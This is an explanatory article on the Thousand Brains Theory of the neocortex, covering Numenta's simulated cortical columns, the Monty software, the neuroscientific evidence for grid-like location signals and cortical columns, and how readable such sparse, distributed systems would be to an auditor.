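# Thousand Brains models of the cortex and how readable their sparse representations are

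## What is the Thousand Brains Theory, and what does it mean to read such a system?

The Thousand Brains Theory is a theory of how the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learns about the world and recognises what is in it. Jeff Hawkins and his co-workers developed it at Numenta, a company in Redwood City, California. Hawkins proposes that thousands of small, similar units each learn a whole object, such as a coffee cup, and compare candidate objects until they settle on one. On the more common view, the brain assembles the cup in stages along a chain of regions, from edges to shapes to the whole object. Monty, a working open-source program, has implemented Hawkins's ideas since 2024.

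A system of this kind poses an unusual problem for an auditor (a person or tool that inspects a system's internals to learn what it knows, believes and aims at) because it doesn't keep its knowledge of cups in one place. Whether many overlapping models make inspection easier or harder depends a good deal on how each unit stores its model, which differs between the brain theory's neurons and Monty.

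### The cortical column

Neurons throughout the neocortex are arranged in layers. They also group vertically into narrow sections that neuroscientists call cortical columns. The neurons in one column all respond to the same small patch of a sensory surface, such as one spot on a fingertip, and those in the next column respond to a different or partly overlapping patch.

Estimates of the size of a cortical column vary. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, give a diameter of around 300 to 600 micrometres. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, use about one square millimetre of cortex, which is at least three times the area. They also note that columns have no physical boundaries and that the term is used for convenience, so "column" refers to a unit of function rather than a visibly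 separate structure.

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all regions of the neocortex are fundamentally the same. In his view, evolution copied one circuit, the column, across the neocortex, and a region that handles vision differs from one that handles touch mostly because it receives different input. His proposal did not explain what a single column could compute that would work for sight, touch, language and mathematics alike. The Thousand Brains Theory is an attempt to answer that question.

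### Three claims about a coffee cup

When you explore a cup with one fingertip and your eyes closed, the column that serves the fingertip receives input about what the skin feels and how the finger is moving. Hawkins and his co-authors claim that the column uses the movement to track the fingertip's location in a reference frame, here a coordinate system fixed to the cup. They propose that every column does this with cells similar to grid cells, which are neurons in an older part of the brain that represent an animal's position in a room. Grid cells keep working in the dark because they update the position by adding up the animal's movements, a process called path integration.

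Once a column has a location, it can attach a feature to it, such as a rim at one point, a smooth wall five centimetres below, or a handle to the side. Together, these features and their locations form the column's object model, which covers the whole cup even though the fingertip touches only a small part at a time. The second claim is that every column learns complete objects in this way, including columns in the regions that first receive signals from the eye or the skin, which are commonly thought to represent only edges and textures.

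Hawkins and colleagues qualified that claim in 2019, saying that a column's capacity is limited and that not every column can learn every object. On the Thousand Brains Project's forum, a team member answering questions about *Intro to the AI Bus*, a recorded talk by Hawkins, added that the team does not know exactly what the "whole objects" in primary visual cortex would be. They might be letters or leaves, or only the parts of a leaf.

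The third claim is that columns reach agreement by exchanging candidate objects, which the theory calls voting. Suppose three fingers land on the cup at once. The index finger meets a rim, which fits a cup, a bowl or a drinking glass. The thumb meets a curved wall, which fits a cup, a glass or a tin. The middle finger slips into a handle, which fits a cup, a jug or a saucepan. Only the cup is on all three lists, so the columns can identify it in a single grasp, where one finger would need several movements. Voting runs over long-range connections between the cells that represent the object, because each column has its own feature and location and only the object is common to them all. Voting can therefore also link touch with sight.

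So no single model of the cup combines its look and its feel. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that there are hundreds, and probably thousands, of models of each object, which is where the theory gets its name. They extend the scheme to abstract concepts such as democracy or a branch of mathematics, which would also have reference frames, with ideas at locations in them.

The neurons in this account hold information in sparse distributed representations (SDRs). An SDR is a long binary code in which each bit represents a cell that is either firing or silent, and only a few per cent of the bits are active at any moment. The active bits represent the meaning together, so codes for similar things share many of them, and losing a few does little damage. A developer's blog post, *The taming of the SDR* (2015), contrasts this with a conventional computer, where one wrong bit makes a memory address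 useless.

### From sequence memory to Monty

Hawkins came to brain theory from the computer industry. According to a biography accompanying his talk *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, he co-founded the handheld-computer makers Palm and Handspring, founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and wrote *On Intelligence* in 2004. Numenta was founded about a year later.

Numenta's early work was on how a layer of neurons might learn what usually comes next in a sequence. Its *HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011) published the methods for others to try, under the name hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). In *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, Hawkins and Ahmad (2016) then gave the approach a more realistic neuron, which recognises many separate sparse patterns instead of adding all its inputs into one sum as the textbook neuron does. Their simulated network learned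 continuously, held several predictions at once and was robust.

A memory for fixed sequences doesn't suit touch, because a finger can move over a cup in any order. In 2017 Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui moved from sequences to objects in a paper on how cortical columns could learn the world's structure. They argued that a column needs a location on the object to predict what it will sense, and showed how columns could vote. The 2019 paper proposed grid cells as the likely source of that location, and Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* presented the theory to general readers in 2021.

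The engineering project began in November of that year with the talk on the "AI bus", an early name for what is now the Cortical Messaging Protocol, the message format shared by Monty's parts. In its whiteboard notes, the Thousand Brains Project compares each column to a miniature brain, but acknowledges that many things about columns were still confusing. In June 2024 Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* reported a $2.7 million award to Numenta to turn the theory into software. Numenta released the code that November under the MIT licence, which permits research and commercial use. According to the project's documentation, the developers named Monty after Mountcastle.

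In January 2025 the Thousand Brains Project left Numenta and became an independent non-profit. In its announcement, the project said that one reason was to protect the research from a corporate buyer who might shelve it. Numenta named Viviane Clay as executive director, with a team of seven full-time employees. The two organisations remain connected, as Hawkins sits on both boards and the project's work relies on Numenta's pledge not to assert its patents. The funding statement in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* lists the Gates Foundation, a South Korean government research programme, the non-profit itself and Numenta.

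Two papers from 2025 present the current state of the theory and of Monty. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative tests of Monty, on a standard set of household objects. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025, revised August 2026) extends the brain theory to objects made of other objects, such as a cup with a logo, and gives a role to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Hawkins is an author of both papers and of those from 2016, 2017 and 2019. Most of the case for the theory and for Monty therefore still comes from the people who built them, although outside researchers have begun to work with the code.

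### The brain theory, the simulations and Monty

Three different things travel under the theory's name, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

The Thousand Brains Theory is a biological hypothesis that anatomy and recordings from living brains can support or weaken. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested some of its ideas in a computational model, particularly those about objects made of other objects.

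The neural simulations are computer models of neurons and synapses, and their cells use SDRs. A simulation can show that a proposed circuit is able to learn and recognise objects, but not that the cortex contains that circuit.

Monty is an engineering system. Its counterpart to a column is a learning module, which stores each object as an explicit three-dimensional graph and contains no simulated neurons or SDRs. Leadholm and colleagues say that their results do not focus on biological realism at the level of implementation. In *Numenta's New Open-Source Community & First Video Releases*, Will invited followers of the older HTM work to join the new project but warned that the two sets of algorithms differ in many ways.

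*Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026), an outside paper that extends Monty to moving objects, compares several of the theory's mechanisms with their software counterparts. The table follows that comparison and adds how the theory and the software each hold several candidates at once.

| | Neurons, as proposed for the cortex and modelled in simulations | Monty |
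|---|---|---|
| Where the sensor is on the object | A pattern of active cells similar to grid cells | Three coordinates |
| A stored object | Learned connections between cells for features and cells for locations | A list of points, each with coordinates, surface direction, curvature and sometimes colour |
| Several candidates at once | Several SDRs active in the same cells, known as a union | Separate hypotheses, each with an object, an orientation, a location and a running score |
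| An input that nothing predicted | Many more cells fire than for a predicted input | The best score stops rising, and the program adds new hypotheses |

The last row shows that two versions of one idea can look very different to someone inspecting the system. In a simulation, an auditor would see a burst of activity and would have to know what it means, while in Monty the same event is a number that stays below a threshold.

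Some outsiders regard the gap as a defect. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) objects that Monty turns each observation into a static dense vector, a plain list of numbers, which discards the order of sensations that the theory treats as fundamental. The gap could narrow. In the forum discussion of the AI bus talk, the team member said that Monty currently passes only its most likely answer up the hierarchy, but that with a format such as SDRs it might pass a union of hypotheses.

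The theory of the cortex, Monty and SDRs therefore have to be judged separately. If neuroscientists looked hard for grid-like cells in cortical columns and found none, Monty would still recognise mugs just as well. Monty's successes are also weak evidence about the brain. Hawkins and colleagues cite them as a demonstration that the proposed computations are useful, which is fair, but roboticists have long used related methods to locate a robot on a map without claiming anything about the cortex. Likewise, seeing the outline of a cup in a printout of one of Monty's graphs doesn't show whether a network of SDRs would be as easy to read.

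### What an auditor would have to do

A system can be easy to read in one respect and hard to read in another, so it helps to divide readability into five tasks, each with its own test of success.

1. Decode a current state. The auditor looks at the system's internal activity at one moment and says what it stands for: a cup, upright, with a bowl still in the running.
2. List what is stored. The auditor produces an inventory of every object model, including those that are not in use.
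3. Trace a decision to its causes. When the system reports a cup, the auditor identifies the touches, stored features and votes that led to the answer, and can say whether it would have changed without one of them.
4. Edit or delete an item. The auditor removes the cup, shows that the system no longer recognises it, and shows that bowls and jugs are unharmed.
5. Establish that nothing was missed. The auditor gives good grounds for believing that the inventory is complete and that no model sits in a place or a form that the search did not cover.

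Hawkins and colleagues point to studies in which researchers decoded complex objects from activity in low-level sensory cortex when they measured larger groups of neurons. These studies had modest success at decoding a current state, but no one can use such recordings to list everything a person knows.

The number of cells examined together also matters. If a population of cells jointly represents an object, each cell takes part in the codes for many objects. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2019 that a neuron observed on its own would then appear to represent a sensory feature. An auditor who examined such a system one cell at a time could measure every cell correctly and still wrongly conclude that the system represented no objects.

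When the system is software, such as a simulation or Monty, an auditor can read every number in memory. The auditor may still lack a codebook, a table that links each code to what it stands for, or simply a usable view of the data. *The taming of the SDR* describes a developer who had written demonstrations of an HTM network and could inspect every cell in it. The developer noticed several problems in those demonstrations only after building a new kind of display, something like a diagram of states with blurred and shifting edges.

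Completeness is the hardest of the five to show because no example can prove that a search found everything, whereas an auditor can demonstrate decoding, tracing or deletion on a well-chosen example. Hundreds of columns may each hold their own model of a cup, so deleting one model doesn't show how many remain.

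## How does a simulated cortical column learn and recognise a whole object?

In Numenta's simulations, a column's model of a cup consists of learned connections between simulated neurons. Hawkins and his colleagues built the column in stages, starting with the model neuron they described in 2016.

### A neuron that predicts

Pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory neurons in the neocortex, have thousands of synapses spread over branching dendrites. Most of these synapses are so far from the cell body that a single one has little effect. But when about 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses receive input at the same moment, the dendrite produces a small spike of its own. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* therefore treats each dendrite segment as a detector for particular patterns of activity in other cells.

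Ten synapses might seem too few to pick out one pattern among thousands of cells. They are enough because the patterns are sparse. Suppose that *a* cells out of *n* are active, and that a segment has *s* synapses and needs at least *θ* of them to receive input. The probability that a random pattern sets it off by mistake is

$$P=\sum_{b=\theta}^{s}\frac{\binom{s}{b}\binom{n-s}{a-b}}{\binom{n}{a}}$$

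In the paper's example, 2,000 of 200,000 cells are active, and the segment connects to 10 cells of its target pattern and needs all 10 to be active. The chance of a false match is 9.8 × 10⁻²¹. If the segment has 20 synapses and still needs only 10 active cells, half of the connected cells can be inactive without preventing recognition, and the formula gives a false-match chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The paper gives 10⁻¹⁸, apparently in error, but the chance is negligible either way. At 20 synapses per pattern, a neuron with 6,000 synapses could recognise about 300 patterns.

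The effect of a match depends on where the synapses are. Those near the cell body carry sensory input and can make the cell fire. A match further out only raises the cell's voltage a little, which Hawkins and Ahmad interpret as a prediction. If the sensory input then arrives, a cell in this predictive state fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and inhibits them before they can fire.

Those neighbours belong to the same minicolumn, a thin vertical group of cells that all respond to the same input. A cortical column contains many minicolumns, which let the network represent one input in different contexts. Suppose it has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C always selects the same minicolumns, but one cell in each is in the predictive state after A and B, and a different cell is after X and B. The first set of cells predicts D and the second predicts Y. If the network receives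 only B and C, with no earlier letter, both sets fire and it predicts both D and Y. If no cell predicted an input, every cell in the selected minicolumns fires.

The network learns by growing connections. Each possible synapse has a value called its permanence, which rises when the synapse contributes to a correct prediction and falls when it is inactive. The synapse counts as connected once its permanence passes a threshold, and all connected synapses have the same strength.

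Hawkins and Ahmad tested a network of 2,048 minicolumns with 32 cells each on repeated sequences mixed with random elements, which limited any predictor to 50 per cent accuracy. The network reached that limit after about 2,500 elements. A version with one cell per minicolumn could not tell contexts apart and reached about 33 per cent. Switching off up to 40 per cent of the cells in the original network had almost no effect.

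### A column with two layers

Touch follows no fixed sequence, so *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning...* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) kept the minicolumns but replaced the previous input with the sensor's location on the object. The model's column has two layers.

The input layer has 2,400 cells, arranged in 150 minicolumns of 16. A feature such as a rim selects 10 minicolumns. The location is a separate SDR with 10 active bits out of 2,400, and a cell enters the predictive state when one of its segments matches at least six of those active bits. At a familiar place on the cup, typically one cell fires in each of the 10 minicolumns, and together these cells represent a rim at that location. If the finger moves along the rim, the same minicolumns are selected but different cells within them fire.

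The output layer has 4,096 cells, and at least 40 of them represent each object. When the column first senses a cup, the network selects a sparse set of output cells, effectively at random, and keeps them active while the sensor visits every feature. As activity in the input layer changes, these output cells form connections from the active input cells. They also connect to one another and to the output cells active in other columns. The model of the cup is therefore a fixed code plus learned links to all the cup's features at their locations. Because the choice of cells is arbitrary, the code alone carries no information about the cup's shape.

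During recognition, an output cell becomes a candidate when enough of the input cells connected to it are active. If the first touch fits both a cup and a bowl, the codes for both become active as a union. On the next touch, the candidates with the most support from previously active output cells become active. If that touch fits both a bowl and a plate, only the code for the bowl remains.

Voting narrows the candidates in the same way. When two columns share a candidate object, their cells for that object support each other over the long-range connections. No central unit counts the votes. The connections can't make a cell fire by themselves, so other columns can influence the choice between candidates but can't impose an object that a column's own input doesn't support. In this scheme the columns exchange only object codes, whereas Monty's modules also exchange poses, as Goria describes.

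### What the two-layer simulations showed

Each test object was a randomly generated list of 10 features at locations. The program counted an object as recognised when, in every column, more than about 30 of the active output cells belonged to that object's stored code and fewer than that belonged to the code of any other object.

In one illustrated run, a single column needed 11 touches to recognise an object, and three columns needed four. Averaged over a library of 100 objects, the number of touches fell quickly as Hawkins and colleagues added columns, eventually reaching one. A single column did nearly as well as an ideal observer, a conventional program that memorises every feature and location and checks them all. An ideal observer without location information needed many more touches and could not distinguish some objects, so a good part of the column's success came from the location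 signal.

Every column in the multi-column simulations received connections from every other, which would require a lot of wiring for thousands of columns. In a reply to markNZed's forum thread, *Paper referenced in A Thousand Brains*, someone who had worked on the simulations explained why so many connections may not be necessary. If 1 per cent of the cells are active, 20 to 30 synapses are enough for a cell to recognise a vote, however many columns take part. The same person recalled that the 2017 paper does not make this point, so its simulations don't test it.

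A single column recognised up to 400 objects without error, but its accuracy declined beyond that. As the column learns more objects, each output cell forms connections to more input cells, until patterns from other objects activate it. The number of available codes is not the limit, because it is vast. Larger layers raised the capacity considerably, while extra columns raised it only a little and mainly made recognition faster.

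Hawkins and colleagues obtained the figure of 400 objects with features drawn from a library of 5,000. Each object had 10 features, so a given feature occurred less than once on average. The test therefore measured how much the column could store but barely showed whether it could tell similar objects apart. The experiments on the number of touches were harder in that respect because they used only 5 to 30 different features, but most involved no more than 100 objects.

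The column also tolerated errors in its input. Hawkins and colleagues switched off some of the active bits and switched on the same number of others at random. After 30 touches, changing 20 per cent of the active bits in the feature or 40 per cent in the location did not affect accuracy, although noise in the location slowed recognition.

All these results depend on a location that the program supplied. A forum post, *Hypothesis for voting in output layer cells*, points out that this location is relative to the object, but the column doesn't know at the start which object it is touching. The post suggests that the location signal, and the learning mode that forces a fixed set of output cells to stay on, might just be placeholders.

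### Working out the location from movement

Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019), in *Locations in the Neocortex*, replaced the supplied location with a layer of simulated grid cells. A grid cell fires at many places in a room that together form a regular triangular lattice. A grid-cell module is a group of these cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so that some cells fire wherever the animal is. When the animal moves, a small bump of activity moves across the module. Because the lattice repeats, a bump that leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite edge.

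One module can't identify a place because its readings repeat at regular intervals. A simplified module might measure distance along a line and repeat every 4 centimetres. If it reads 1, the sensor could be at 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 centimetres. If a second module repeats every 5 centimetres and reads 3, the sensor could be at 3, 8, 13 or 18. Only 13 fits both, so together the modules can identify any whole centimetre in a 20-centimetre stretch. Lewis and colleagues give the example of 10 modules that can each distinguish 25 positions, for a total of 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations. Biological modules differ in both spacing and orientation, but the simulations varied only the orientation.

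Movement updates every module by the same rule:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow (\phi_i + M_i d) \bmod 1$$

Here *φᵢ* is the position of the bump in module *i*, *d* is the sensor's movement, and *Mᵢ* converts that movement to the module's scale and orientation. The remainder operation (mod 1) wraps the bump around at the edges. Because the rule adds up displacements, a finger that returns to the handle by a different route produces the same code.

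When the column starts learning a new object, each module is set to a random position. The codes for places on a cup are therefore very unlikely to match those for places on a bowl, so a full location code identifies both the object and the place on it. Lewis and colleagues used this to judge whether their network had recognised an object, since it has no output layer.

It also removes the circularity in the earlier model. When a column senses a feature on an unidentified object, it activates every location where it has sensed that feature before. Each module then has several bumps of activity, one for each candidate location, and shifts them all as the sensor moves.

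The 2017 column had an input layer and an output layer, and the 2019 column had a location layer and an input layer. Kawakami (2025) combined them into one column with all three layers in *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model*. He had to add formulas for the feedback from the output layer, which the original had left optional. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins and colleagues assign the same three roles to layers of the cortex: locations to layer 6a, features to layer 4 and objects to layer 3.

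### A cup and a bowl in three touches

Suppose a three-layer column has learned two features each of a cup and a bowl. Both have a rim. Three centimetres below the rim, the cup has a handle and the bowl has a smooth wall. To keep the numbers small, suppose also that the location layer has only the two simplified modules above, one with four cells and one with five, each numbered from 0. Each module's bump moves one cell per centimetre.

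When the column learned the cup, the bumps happened to start at cells 1 and 3 for the rim, so moving down to the handle took them to cells 0 and 1. For the bowl, they started at cells 3 and 0, so the wall was at cells 2 and 3. Later, the finger touched the cup's rim, moved down to the handle and returned to the rim.

| Step | Four-cell module | Five-cell module | Input layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
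| First touch: rim | 1 and 3 | 3 and 0 | All cells in the rim's minicolumns fire | Cup and bowl |
| Move down 3 cm | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Cells for the cup's handle and the bowl's wall become predictive | Cup and bowl |
| Second touch: handle | 0 | 1 | Only the cells for the cup's handle fire | Cup |
| Move up 3 cm | 1 | 3 | Cells for the cup's rim become predictive | Cup |
| Third touch: rim | 1 | 3 | Only the cells for the cup's rim fire | Cup |

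The first and third touches bring the same sensation but produce different activity. At the first touch, no cell has predicted the rim, so all the cells in its minicolumns fire and activate the representations of both objects. By the third touch, the column has identified the cup, so only the cells for a rim on a cup fire.

The first row also shows the model's main weakness: the location layer does not record which active cell in one module belongs with which in the other. Cells 1 and 3 are active in one module and cells 3 and 0 in the other, so two real candidates produce four combinations, two of which belong to neither object. With many objects and many candidates, some accidental combinations will match a location that the column has stored.

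### How many objects a column can tell apart

Lewis and colleagues measured this limit with objects made of 10 features on a four-by-four grid. The network learned each object from a single pass over its points, then had to recognise it from the same points in a different order. In one experiment, 10 modules learned 100 objects built from a pool of 10 different features. With 40 × 40 cells per module, the network was nearly as fast as an ideal observer, which usually needed three or four touches. With 30 × 30 cells it needed more touches but always recognised the object eventually. With 27 × 27 cells it often failed to settle on an object at all.

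A rough calculation shows why the decline is so steep. In that experiment each feature occurred at about 100 places, so one touch put about 100 bumps into every module. Each bump covers four to seven cells, so together they activate about half of a 27 × 27 module but only about 30 per cent of a 40 × 40 one. A cell in the input layer accepts a location when at least 8 of the 10 modules match. If half of the cells are active, each of the roughly 900 wrong locations stored has about a 5 per cent chance of being accepted. If 30 per cent are active, the chance is about 0.2 per cent.

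For the same reason, the network can recognise far fewer objects than there are possible codes. Lewis and colleagues defined capacity as the largest number of objects the network could learn while still recognising 90 per cent of them. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of cells per module and the number of different features. Each extra module helped less than the one before, and a network with a single module could settle on a location but not on an object.

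They also found that the limit is better expressed by how common an object's rarest feature is than by a number of objects. With 10 modules of 10 × 10 cells, the network could reliably recognise an object if its rarest feature occurred at no more than about 10 places across everything the column had learned. Once the finger reaches that feature, few enough candidates remain for more common features to identify the object. The capacity of a column therefore depends on how often features recur in the objects it learns, as well as on its size.

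### From synthetic objects to handwritten digits

The 2019 model works in two dimensions and recognises an object only in the orientation it learned. It receives each movement already expressed in the object's reference frame, so it solves for location but not orientation. Roux and van den Heever (2022), in *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells*, added orientation-selective cells to the model so that it could recognise rotated objects.

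Leadholm, Lewis and Ahmad (2021), in *Grid Cell Path Integration For Movement-Based Visual Object Recognition*, moved from synthetic objects to images of handwritten digits. Their network had 40 modules of 50 × 50 cells and received each digit as 25 small patches, in any order. Most of its correct answers came after fewer than 10 patches. With few training examples and patches in arbitrary order, it kept its accuracy while a conventional recurrent network did not, although the researchers expected the conventional network to catch up with enough examples.

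Two parts of that system were not part of the column model. A conventional neural network, trained on 54,000 labelled digits, extracted the features. The program also used the sensor's true position on the digit when it compared the column's activity with the stored classes. The result shows that grid-cell codes can be used to recognise new examples of a class, but not that a column could do the whole task alone.

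Both grid-cell models also need modules that can hold several bumps at once and move them together. Neuroscientists don't usually attribute this property to grid cells. In the continuous attractor network, one leading account of grid cells, competing bumps would normally collapse into one. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a module might instead alternate rapidly between the bumps.

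## How good is the evidence that the cortex works this way?

Testing whether the cortex contains a circuit like the simulated one requires anatomy and recordings from living brains, which support some of Hawkins's claims much better than others. Many parts of the neocortex carry signals about location. There is far less evidence that these signals represent where a sensor is on an object, as the theory requires, or that each column stores whole objects.

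### Grid-like signals in brain scans

Neuroscientists first found grid cells in rats, in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. They can rarely record single neurons in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in metabolic activity across thousands of neurons at once. Grid cells are hard to detect this way because neighbouring cells fire at different places, so their total activity should hardly vary with a person's position.

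In *Evidence for grid cells in a human memory network* (2010), Doeller, Barry and Burgess looked for an effect of direction instead. In rats, the lattices of different grid cells point the same way, and some grid cells fire most when the animal runs along one of the lattice's axes. A triangular lattice has three axes, each with two directions, so the total signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of travel turns through a full circle.

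Doeller and colleagues scanned 42 men as they collected and replaced objects in a virtual meadow. They used half of the data to estimate the orientation of each man's lattice, and the other half to test whether activity rose when he moved along it. In a search of the whole brain, only the right entorhinal cortex showed this effect, and only for fast movement. A second analysis, which looked for a weaker signal when someone had recently travelled at 60 degrees to the current direction, pointed to several other regions. When they applied the original test to those regions alone, they found a weaker six-fold pattern in medial prefrontal, medial parietal and lateral temporal cortex. A control region in the visual cortex didn't show it.

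In *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) found the same pattern when people navigated a two-dimensional space of concepts. It appeared in regions including the entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. This gives some support to the idea that abstract concepts have reference frames. Hawkins and colleagues cite both studies, along with single-neuron recordings from human frontal cortex, as signs that the neocortex has cells like grid cells.

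Other groups have replicated the entorhinal signal several times, and Graichen, Linder and colleagues (2025) reported a version of it for visual space in *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation*. But some careful attempts have failed to find it. *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* (2023) reports the signal in people watching someone else navigate, but no significant signal when 45 of them navigated for themselves.

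*Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals in a passive navigation human fMRI study* (Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these failures. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and tested 110 people. They found no six-fold signal, and a wider check with 207 people found none either. For the right hemisphere, they calculated that the data from the 110 were about seven times as likely without a signal as with one. For the left, the data were nearly nine times as likely without one. The result was inconclusive for younger people's right entorhinal cortex, where earlier studies had found the signal most consistently. An unexpected seven-fold pattern was significant on the left, but it appeared on the right instead when the researchers smoothed the data.

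Their participants watched a fixed route they could not control, and each run sampled each direction only three or four times. An earlier study with the same passive task and a stronger scanner also did not find the signal. In rats, passive transport disrupts grid cells, so the signal may depend on active movement. That dependence could fit the theory, because its columns update their locations from the brain's own movement commands.

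Even the positive results leave the source of the signal uncertain. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated three ways grid cells might produce it. In the best explanation, many grid cells also respond to head direction, and their preferred directions line up with the lattice. The evidence for that alignment in Doeller's paper comes from 18 cells in eight rats, and Bin Khalid and colleagues say the alignment needs further confirmation. Doeller and colleagues also acknowledge that they could measure the effects of direction and speed but not of location, so cells other than grid cells might be responsible.

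Scans are also too coarse to test a claim about every column. Each volume element in the 2026 study was 2.6 millimetres across. Even if a column takes up a full square millimetre, one element could cover about seven columns.

### Location cells in sensory cortex

Recordings from single cells are closer to the kind of evidence that would support the theory. For *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*, Long and Zhang (2021) recorded 2,025 cells in eight rats as they searched a box for food. The cells were in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body sensation. Long and Zhang classed 72 of them, or 3.6 per cent, as grid cells. About 1 per cent of randomly shuffled data would pass their threshold, so about 20 cells would have qualified by chance. They also found cells that responded to particular places, to head direction and to walls.

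The grids had an average spacing of 43 centimetres, so a coffee cup would fit between two firing locations. These cells tracked the rat's position in the box, but the theory requires cells that track the position of a paw or a whisker on an object, which the experiment didn't test for. When Long and Zhang trimmed the whiskers of two more rats, they still found 17 grid cells among 461 cells, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on whisker touch.

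A review, *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022), calls these findings and similar ones from the rat's secondary visual cortex preliminary. It says the same cells might also respond to tactile or visual scenes, but nobody had yet checked. Testing this would tell us much more about the theory than another recording of rats in a box.

A closer parallel comes from a monkey study described by Kransberg and colleagues, in which cells in the entorhinal cortex fired in a grid-like pattern as the animal's gaze moved over a still picture. The cells followed where the eyes were pointing while the body stayed still, much as Hawkins proposes for visual columns. This shows that a grid code can follow a sensor, but not that the neocortex has such a code, because the cells were in the entorhinal cortex. Another team found that only about 2 per cent of cells in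 the hippocampal and entorhinal region of freely moving macaques were grid-like. If such cells are that rare in the region best known for them, a small sample from the neocortex could easily miss them.

Other kinds of location signal are widespread. Haggerty and Ji (2015), in *Activities of visual cortical and hippocampal neurons co-fluctuate in freely moving rats*, found that many cells in the primary visual cortex fired at specific places on a track, slightly ahead of place cells in the hippocampus. *The Optically Guided and Pre-assembled Implantation Cranial Window Reveals Cortical Spatial Representations* (2026) reports position-tuned cells in recordings of 21,082 cells across the upper cortex of four mice in a maze. However, a cell that fires at one place in a maze isn't necessarily a grid cell, and the location is again that of the animal itself.

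The frame of reference also seems to vary between areas. Mimica, Tombaz and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral decomposition reveals rich encoding structure employed across neocortex in rats*, recorded about 4,500 cells from the visual, auditory, somatosensory and motor cortex of seven rats. Cells in visual and auditory cortex mostly encoded how the head was oriented or moving relative to the world. Cells in somatosensory and motor cortex mostly encoded the trunk and head relative to the rat's own body. Neither frame is centred on an object, as it would be for a column that locates a fingertip on a cup, but the rats were foraging, not exploring objects. About half of the somatosensory cells matched none of the 23 features that the researchers examined, so the study can't rule out an object-centred signal among them.

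### Is the column a repeated unit?

In the 1950s Mountcastle recorded from the somatosensory cortex of cats and found that vertically arranged cells responded to similar stimulation. The responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre. Physiologists found similar patterns in other areas, and *The life of the cortical column* (2016) describes how the column came to be seen as an "elementary unit of organization" for the whole cortex. The evidence is strongest in the visual cortex of primates. *Columnar connectome* (2019) lists several methods, including electrodes, optical imaging and high-resolution fMRI, that show cells in a column responding together to a single stimulus.

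The visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams made the best-known objection in a 2005 review, *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. They came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function", as *The life of the cortical column* recounts.

Much of their case rests on comparisons between animals. Many mammals have columns of visual cells that prefer edges at the same angle. Rats and squirrels lack these columns, yet their individual cells are highly selective for angle. Guinea pigs have barrels, the clusters of cells that process input from the whiskers in some rodents, but don't sweep their whiskers to explore. Cats and raccoons have whiskers but no barrels. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns, which separate input from the two eyes in the visual cortex. Others had them in only part of the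 primary visual cortex, though their vision was intact.

Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, add that columns have no clear anatomical boundaries and that many areas aren't organized in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of sound features are often confined to particular layers. Mountcastle later tried to solve the boundary problem by making the much thinner minicolumn the basic unit, but about 90 per cent of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away from their minicolumn. Haueis and Margulies conclude that these problems have persisted through seven decades of better methods, and that neuroscientists should stop treating the column as the building block of the cortex, though the term may still be useful for other purposes.

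How much this weakens the Thousand Brains Theory depends on which kind of column it requires. Hawkins and his co-authors already treat the column's edges as a matter of convenience, so they can accept that anatomists find no boundaries. The comparisons between species are also less damaging than they look, because they show that animals can see well without a particular visible arrangement of cells, and two patches of cortex could have the same circuit whether or not their cells form stripes.

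A leading alternative to the column is the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that repeats across the cortex without fixed borders. It keeps much of what Hawkins's theory needs, but Haueis and Margulies consider it unsettled whether all mammals share this pattern. Even if they do, a continuous sheet of repeated wiring would not by itself divide into semi-independent units that each hold a model and vote. The number of models in the sheet would depend partly on where an observer drew the borders between units.

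In a reply to the 2005 review, quoted in the forum thread *The Cortical Column*, Numenta suggested that larger columns probably emerge through learning and that its theory doesn't strictly require them. But that reply concerned the older sequence-memory theory, in which the important unit was the minicolumn. The Thousand Brains Theory depends much more on the larger column.

Evidence about the wiring is mixed. Mimica and colleagues used the timing of spikes to infer 247 connections between pairs of cells in the visual cortex and 107 in the auditory cortex, and the patterns differed. In the auditory cortex, for instance, cells that responded to movement inhibited cells that responded to sound, which could help a rat ignore noises it makes. This suggests that areas use similar signals for different purposes. The areas could still share a common circuit, because one learning rule could produce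 different connections from different input.
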